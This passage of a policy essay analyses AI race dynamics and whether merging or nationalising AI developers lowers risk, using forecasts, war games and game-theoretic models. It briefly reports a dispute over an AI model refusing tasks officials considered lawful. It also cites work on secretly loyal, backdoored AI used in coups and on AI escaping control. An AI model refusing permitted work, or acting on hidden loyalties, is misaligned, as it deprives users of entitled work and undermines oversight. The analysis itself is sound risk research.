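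Public forecasting sites offer further estimates, but of lower quality. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, with 69 participants, gave a 12 percent chance that the group would belong to a nationalised organisation. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US government mandate security clearance from the employees* (2025) gave a 40 percent chance of such a rule for leading researchers before 2028. There is no public sign of one yet.

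On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the probability for *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* fell from 37 percent in November 2024 to 21 percent in February 2026. The question covers the years before 2030, so some of the fall came from having less time left. With the same risk each year, the probability would have fallen to about 30 percent. The further fall to 21 percent suggests that bettors came to think a takeover less likely. The February figure predates the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and the June letter, so it is badly out of date.

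The sites are also inconsistent. In January 2025, Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* linked to a market with a 42 percent probability that a top American laboratory would be nationalised by 2030. Another market had a 44 percent probability for any frontier laboratory in the United States or Britain by 2035. The second figure should be more than two points higher than the first, because it covers five more years and a second country.

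### War games

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a war game in which teams play governments and AI companies competing to build very powerful AI. Nationalisation happened in a large minority of games, and direct competition between states often required it. However, they count public-private partnerships as nationalisation. They found these partnerships easier to arrange in the United States and full nationalisation easier in China.

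In most of the games, governments reacted slowly and the companies pulled ahead. Players then tried to negotiate near the end under time pressure, and usually failed to find terms that suited both states. Some governments acted firmly on safety early on and later turned to other goals. The games are limited evidence that governments would delay and then rush, because the designers built in part of that pattern by making the companies race ahead unless governments took the initiative. The findings also rest on the recollections of three people who ran the games.

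RAND's exercise started closer to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which officials learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has reached artificial general intelligence and asks for government support. Participants often wanted to help the developers by investing in them, loosening energy rules and giving them access to government data.

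They disagreed about how drastic the response should be, and much depended on whether they thought the first country to build such a system would keep a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about the technology itself leaned towards an understanding with China, even if the United States lost some of its lead as a result. In the threshold model, a belief in a lasting first-mover advantage raises L, the harm from coming second. A government could therefore cross its threshold because its advisers had changed their minds about whether the advantage would last, even if China had made no new progress.

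## How the number of developers and state ownership affect the risks of a race

Officials might merge or take over AI developers to beat a foreign rival, but also because they think the race itself is dangerous. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of that danger. In these models, a developer that gets ahead keeps most of the reward while a disaster hurts everyone, so each developer takes more risk than it would if they all decided together. Having fewer developers mostly lowers the risk in these models, but the models leave out governments almost entirely.

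### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known of these models. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is the team's enmity towards its rivals, which ranges from 0, when it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

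Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, so its payoff from overtaking is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up behind, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. When e is 1, a leader with a lead (Δ) of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the probability of disaster is 70 percent. A lead of 0.8 would reduce that probability to 20 percent.

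Adding teams tends to bring the top two closer together. If each of n teams is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to μ, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). Averaging the risk over all possible gaps gives, when μ is at least e,

risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

With e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 42 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five.

### Which developers merge

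Those averages assume randomly selected teams, but the effect of a real merger depends on which teams merge. For example, four hypothetical developers might have capabilities of 1.8, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6, with e still at 1.

| Merger | Top two afterwards | Lead | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 and 1.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| First and second, with a capability of 1.8 | 1.8 and 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Third and fourth, with a capability of 1.0 | 1.8 and 1.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
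| Third and fourth, with a capability of 1.7 | 1.8 and 1.7 | 0.1 | 90% |

Each merger leaves three developers, but the resulting risk ranges from 20 to 90 percent. The merger that reduces the risk most, between the two strongest companies, is also the one antitrust authorities have the most reason to block. A leader that buys a straggler reduces the risk only if the purchase makes the leader more capable. Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection could end up like the case in the last row if Microsoft's own models catch up with the leader's.

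### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team then chooses the same level of safety, s. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also adds x to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

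If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The table gives the probability of disaster in all three cases with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| Teams | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
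| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Removing one team lowers the risk more when there are few teams. With full information, going from five teams to four lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points, and going from three to two lowers it by about 11.

Adding teams can reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, with e at 0.5 and μ at 4, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. It falls because only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

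The finding that ignorance is safest assumes that even the slightest lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models a race between two developers in which luck also affects who wins. In this model, publishing capabilities often makes the race safer, because developers compete less when they learn that one is far ahead of the other.

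They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The risk rises when the loser's AI matters more, because laggards cut more corners and each developer relies on the other to be careful. A laggard's exit would then improve safety, which it does not do in the original model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the claim that laggards cut more corners, based on a short, simplified race. However, the finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the risks in the experiment fell only on the participants, not on everyone.

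### Gan's three laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the harm from competition. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between the arrival of an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. It uses another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

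Going slower gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all the laboratories. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning it.

Gan measures danger by adding up the hazard of every month, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). A racing laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces H by at least

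Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. Each month of head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about κ, or 7.5 percent. π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, which is one half when there are three laboratories. For three laboratories, the sum is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. If one rule set the same research share for all of them, they would together accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent, because none would fall behind the others.

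| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Two racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures in the row for three racing laboratories are mostly assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and set κ so that the laboratories would choose to spend 50 percent on research. The other rows follow from those choices. If full-speed development has a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead, the common rule cuts it to 3.8 percent, so the gap is much smaller.

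Reducing the number of laboratories from five to four changes nothing here, because in both cases they spend as much on research as the model allows. Reducing it from three to two lowers the probability by 22 percentage points, about a third of the reduction under the common rule. With a single laboratory, the hurdle falls to r, as it does under the common rule, so in this model a complete merger would be as safe as perfect coordination.

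Weaker measures achieve less. If the rule could delay the laboratories by at most a year, the probability would be 47 percent. If only one laboratory slowed to the common-rule share, its two rivals would cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the probability would be 57 percent. If every laboratory raised its safety share to 25 percent, the probability would be 53.6 percent if they kept racing and 4.1 percent under a common rule. The White House Accord does not slow the race in Gan's model because it sets no limit on speed.

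Publishing every research finding immediately would work as well as the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. But in practice, publication is delayed, and it helps foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Gan's model has other important limits. Laboratories pick one research share and never change it, cannot choose their safety effort, and care about the final prize but not about revenue along the way. Gan also assumes that an extra laboratory adds no danger by itself if all of them do the same share of research. Without that assumption, each laboratory can do less research as their number grows, although total risk still rose in the cases Gan tried, from one laboratory to five. The benefit of delay comes from what safety researchers learn in the meantime, so if they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger.

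### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect building artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good.

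An invented example shows why a company might do this. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster costs every company 300, and the probability of disaster is 30 percent. A company on its own would expect to lose 20 by going ahead (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300), so it would stop. If a rival is going ahead anyway, the company would expect to lose 90 by staying out, but 55 by joining with an even chance of winning. It would join unless its own entry raised the probability of disaster to 40 percent or more.

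Each company would be better off if both stopped. In a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending heavily on the race.

Limiting compute also has mixed effects in the model. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies, extra resources can make the outcome safer because the companies spend part of them on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This policy would be unusual because the government would both protect an oligopoly and subsidise it.

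### Restraint without a merger

Companies may not need to merge to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which represents what researchers know about controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable company passes the threshold, and generally grows more likely the further past it the company gets.

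If the hazard above the threshold is constant, both companies do better by staying level with safety than by racing forever when that hazard is greater than

(1 − g)(α − β)

Here α − β is the rate at which each company's profits grow if both go at full speed, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If profits would grow by 10 percent a year and safety advances half as fast as capability can advance, the hazard has to be above 5 percent a year.

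The companies race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, because each then knows that the other will also hold back. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety progress makes restraint more likely.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its newest models for a time can break the truce and build a larger lead before its rival responds. A rival might not know about a model like Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2." The finding that ignorance is safest comes from a different setting, the earlier model, in which teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. Developers that watch each other for years are closer to the situation that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

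In all these models, developers left to themselves can race faster than is good for them. In the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having more developers also makes the race riskier. Fudenberg and Koh's model always has two companies, so it cannot test this, though a truce among more companies would presumably be harder to monitor.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues disagree with Gan about how much restraint is possible without a binding rule. They expect rivals to slow down when one company credibly commits to doing so, but in Gan's main case the rivals slow down only a little.

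### Public owners and shared profits

A government could also change how much developers mind losing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a promise by every developer to give away a fraction τ of any enormous profits. In the Armstrong model this reduces enmity to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

where d measures how much developers dislike the causes that get the money, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

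With five teams and e = 1, giving half the profits to causes that the developers value fully would reduce the risk from 67 to 45 percent. That is nearly as good as reducing the number of teams to two. If every developer gave 5 percent, the share Anthropic has promised to its public benefit fund, the risk would fall by only about 1.5 percentage points.

Senator Sanders's 50 percent levy would not reduce enmity if executives regarded the money as lost (d = 1). A government with enough votes could instead replace the executives, or order companies it controlled to stop racing each other.

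The state could also start its own developer. According to UChicago Harris, a public project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private companies to be more careful. The project would also add a competitor to the race, so any safety benefit depends on it staying cautious when it falls behind.

The nuclear arms race suggests that state ownership of AI developers might not prevent a race from compromising safety. Mayak, the state plant that made plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, had no competing company, but the Soviet Union was racing the United States. The plant's managers began pouring radioactive waste into the Techa River in 1949, and a waste tank there exploded in 1957 after its cooling failed.

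### One project: security and speed

A government might go further and combine its country's developers into one project, perhaps without having to buy them. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the American government take up so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, though whether the law allows this is contested.

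Forethought has published the most thorough comparison of a single Western AI project with several. It concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but stresses how uncertain this is.

Security is one of the better arguments for a single project. If three companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their model weights to thieves in a given year, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of them will. A single project could face twice the risk of any one company, or 20 percent, and the overall chance of a theft would still be lower. It would also have more money for security and closer help from the government.

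But a project meant to decide a contest between states would attract earlier and more determined attacks. If it grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it would also have more employees to bribe and more buildings to guard. Forethought thinks the government could protect several companies well enough.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that any project could keep its secrets, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design. Katzke and Futerman also warn that isolating staff and watching them constantly might put off the best researchers.

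A single project might be faster because it could pool everyone's compute. The extra speed could make the race safer, since a country with a longer lead has more time to stop for safety work when its models become dangerous.

Suppose the United States is 24 months from a dangerous capability and China is 31 months away. That seven-month lead is about the average that Epoch AI measured. If pooling compute saves the United States a quarter of its time, it finishes in 18 months and its lead grows to 13 months. If China responds by pooling its own compute and also saves a quarter, it finishes in just over 23 months. The American lead falls to about five months, and both countries have had less time for safety research.

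Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also use up the time that pooling saves. Forethought adds that China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off the project's chip supply.

### Safety inside a single project

Ending competition between Western companies would remove one reason to neglect safety, but competition also encourages some safety work. Companies examine their rivals' models for faults, and they publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their competitors. Forethought also argues that regulation could control much of the racing between companies, so ending competition should be compared with regulating several developers. That argument has weakened a little since 2024, because Congress has still not passed binding safety rules for the race.

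Hastings-Woodhouse describes how to make a centralised project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Congress would create a board of technical experts that could approve or refuse new training runs. Either leaders or technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Staff would have to report at regular intervals, whenever training compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Anyone worried about safety could object through a representative, who would keep the objector's name secret.

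For urgent warnings, the report suggests copying CRITIC, a system created in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The hardest proposal to carry out may be that leaders stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they find they can't do it safely. If Congress had funded the project to beat China, the project's leaders would find it politically difficult to stop. Forethought makes this point about centralising in general. A board might have the formal power to refuse a training run, but its members would be under the most pressure to approve it when China was catching up.

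### The rival state's response

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but they argue that this is a reason not to race. A rival that also believed this would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. The rival might hope to avoid a nuclear war by limiting the attack to hacking or conventional weapons.

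Good security would make the problem worse, because a rival that couldn't steal the technology would have more reason to destroy it. The rival might hold back if it expected to win, but that would require a close race, and a close race leaves no time for safety.

Secrecy can give a project away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin after noticing that American scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. Today a rival could also track electricity use and chip purchases.

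Some experts doubt that superintelligence would bring such an advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear states could find countermeasures. However, Rendall et al. point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

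Katzke and Futerman believe that two well-informed states would rather both hold back than race, provided each trusted the other. Take invented payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 4 for racing alone, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back while the other races. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, a state should hold back too when

10q > 4q + 2(1 − q), or q > 25%

If racing alone is worth 9 to the state, it needs to be 67 percent sure that its rival won't race before it holds back. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the state should race whatever the rival does. The argument therefore depends on officials believing that winning alone would be worse for them than no race at all, which they might not believe if they trusted their own engineers.

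In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10 percent to change that decision.

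They expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. That seems doubtful as long as the same companies use the same chips for both. A single government project might be easier to inspect than five companies, however.

Several other researchers think the race between states is avoidable. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that each side can influence whether the other races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium if an uncontrolled AI would harm each of them more than a safe victory would benefit it. By contrast, a RAND model suggests that states will have reasons to speed up until they find a way to coordinate. If a race isn't inevitable, announcing a national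 project could help to start one.

### Concentration of power

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that too few people would control it. A company that mistreats its customers or hides a danger has competitors with the expertise and motive to expose it. A single project would have no competitors and little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else might have to use weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the president than any of several companies could.

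In the worst case, the leaders of a single AI project, or the president, could use it to seize power. Coups normally need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, but AI could do much of their work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, or secretly loyal because someone had tampered with their training. They also warn that a small group could have sole access to the most powerful systems. A single project makes sole access much easier and leaves fewer outside experts who might detect a secret loyalty.

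One safeguard against a coup is to train models to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about a model that refused tasks officials considered lawful, and officials planning a coup would probably also call their orders lawful.

Supporters of a single project can reply that its power could be limited by design. It could train and test models but leave private companies to adapt them and sell access. Congress could restrict its right to lobby or buy media companies. Forethought likes these ideas but considers them less reliable than competition, because a government can repeal its own rules.

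Keeping several developers does not guarantee that power stays dispersed. Musk already controls SpaceX almost alone, and one developer could pull far ahead of the others. Forethought suggests requiring a developer with such a lead to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

How to weigh these dangers depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose centralising AI development in a single project removed a quarter of that risk but added 5 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and the two outcomes were equally bad. Centralising would then be worthwhile only if the risk of losing control started above 20 percent. Forethought's researchers put that risk below 10 percent, while it is 75 percent in Gan's main case. So people who agree on everything else could still disagree about whether to centralise.

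### Two races at once

Models of races between companies usually assume a single contest, but American developers compete with one another and with China at the same time. A merger between American developers ends the race between the merging companies but may intensify the race with China.

The Armstrong model can show this if enmity differs between rivals. A leader then has to keep its safety at or below Δ/e for each rival. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7 and an enmity of 0.5 towards each other, while the best Chinese developer has a capability of 1.4 and enmity between the countries is 1.

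| Situation | Rival that limits the leader's safety | Δ/e | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any merger | The other American company | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 80% |
| The Americans merge and stay at 1.8 | China | 0.4/1 = 0.4 | 60% |
| China pools its developers and reaches 1.6 | China | 0.2/1 = 0.2 | 80% |
| China pools its developers and reaches 1.7 | China | 0.1/1 = 0.1 | 90% |

The American merger reduces the risk at first. If China responds by pooling its own developers, the benefit can disappear, and the race can become more dangerous than it was before the merger, even with fewer competitors. In Richardson's equations, too, a step by one government can provoke a larger one by the other.

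China's response to a merger of American AI developers would probably depend on the reason for the merger. Chinese officials have so far reacted more to what American models can do than to who controls them. A merger that let the developers slow down might therefore provoke little response. One that pooled their compute to win the race, which is the aim of most proposals for a national project, would give China much more reason to speed up.
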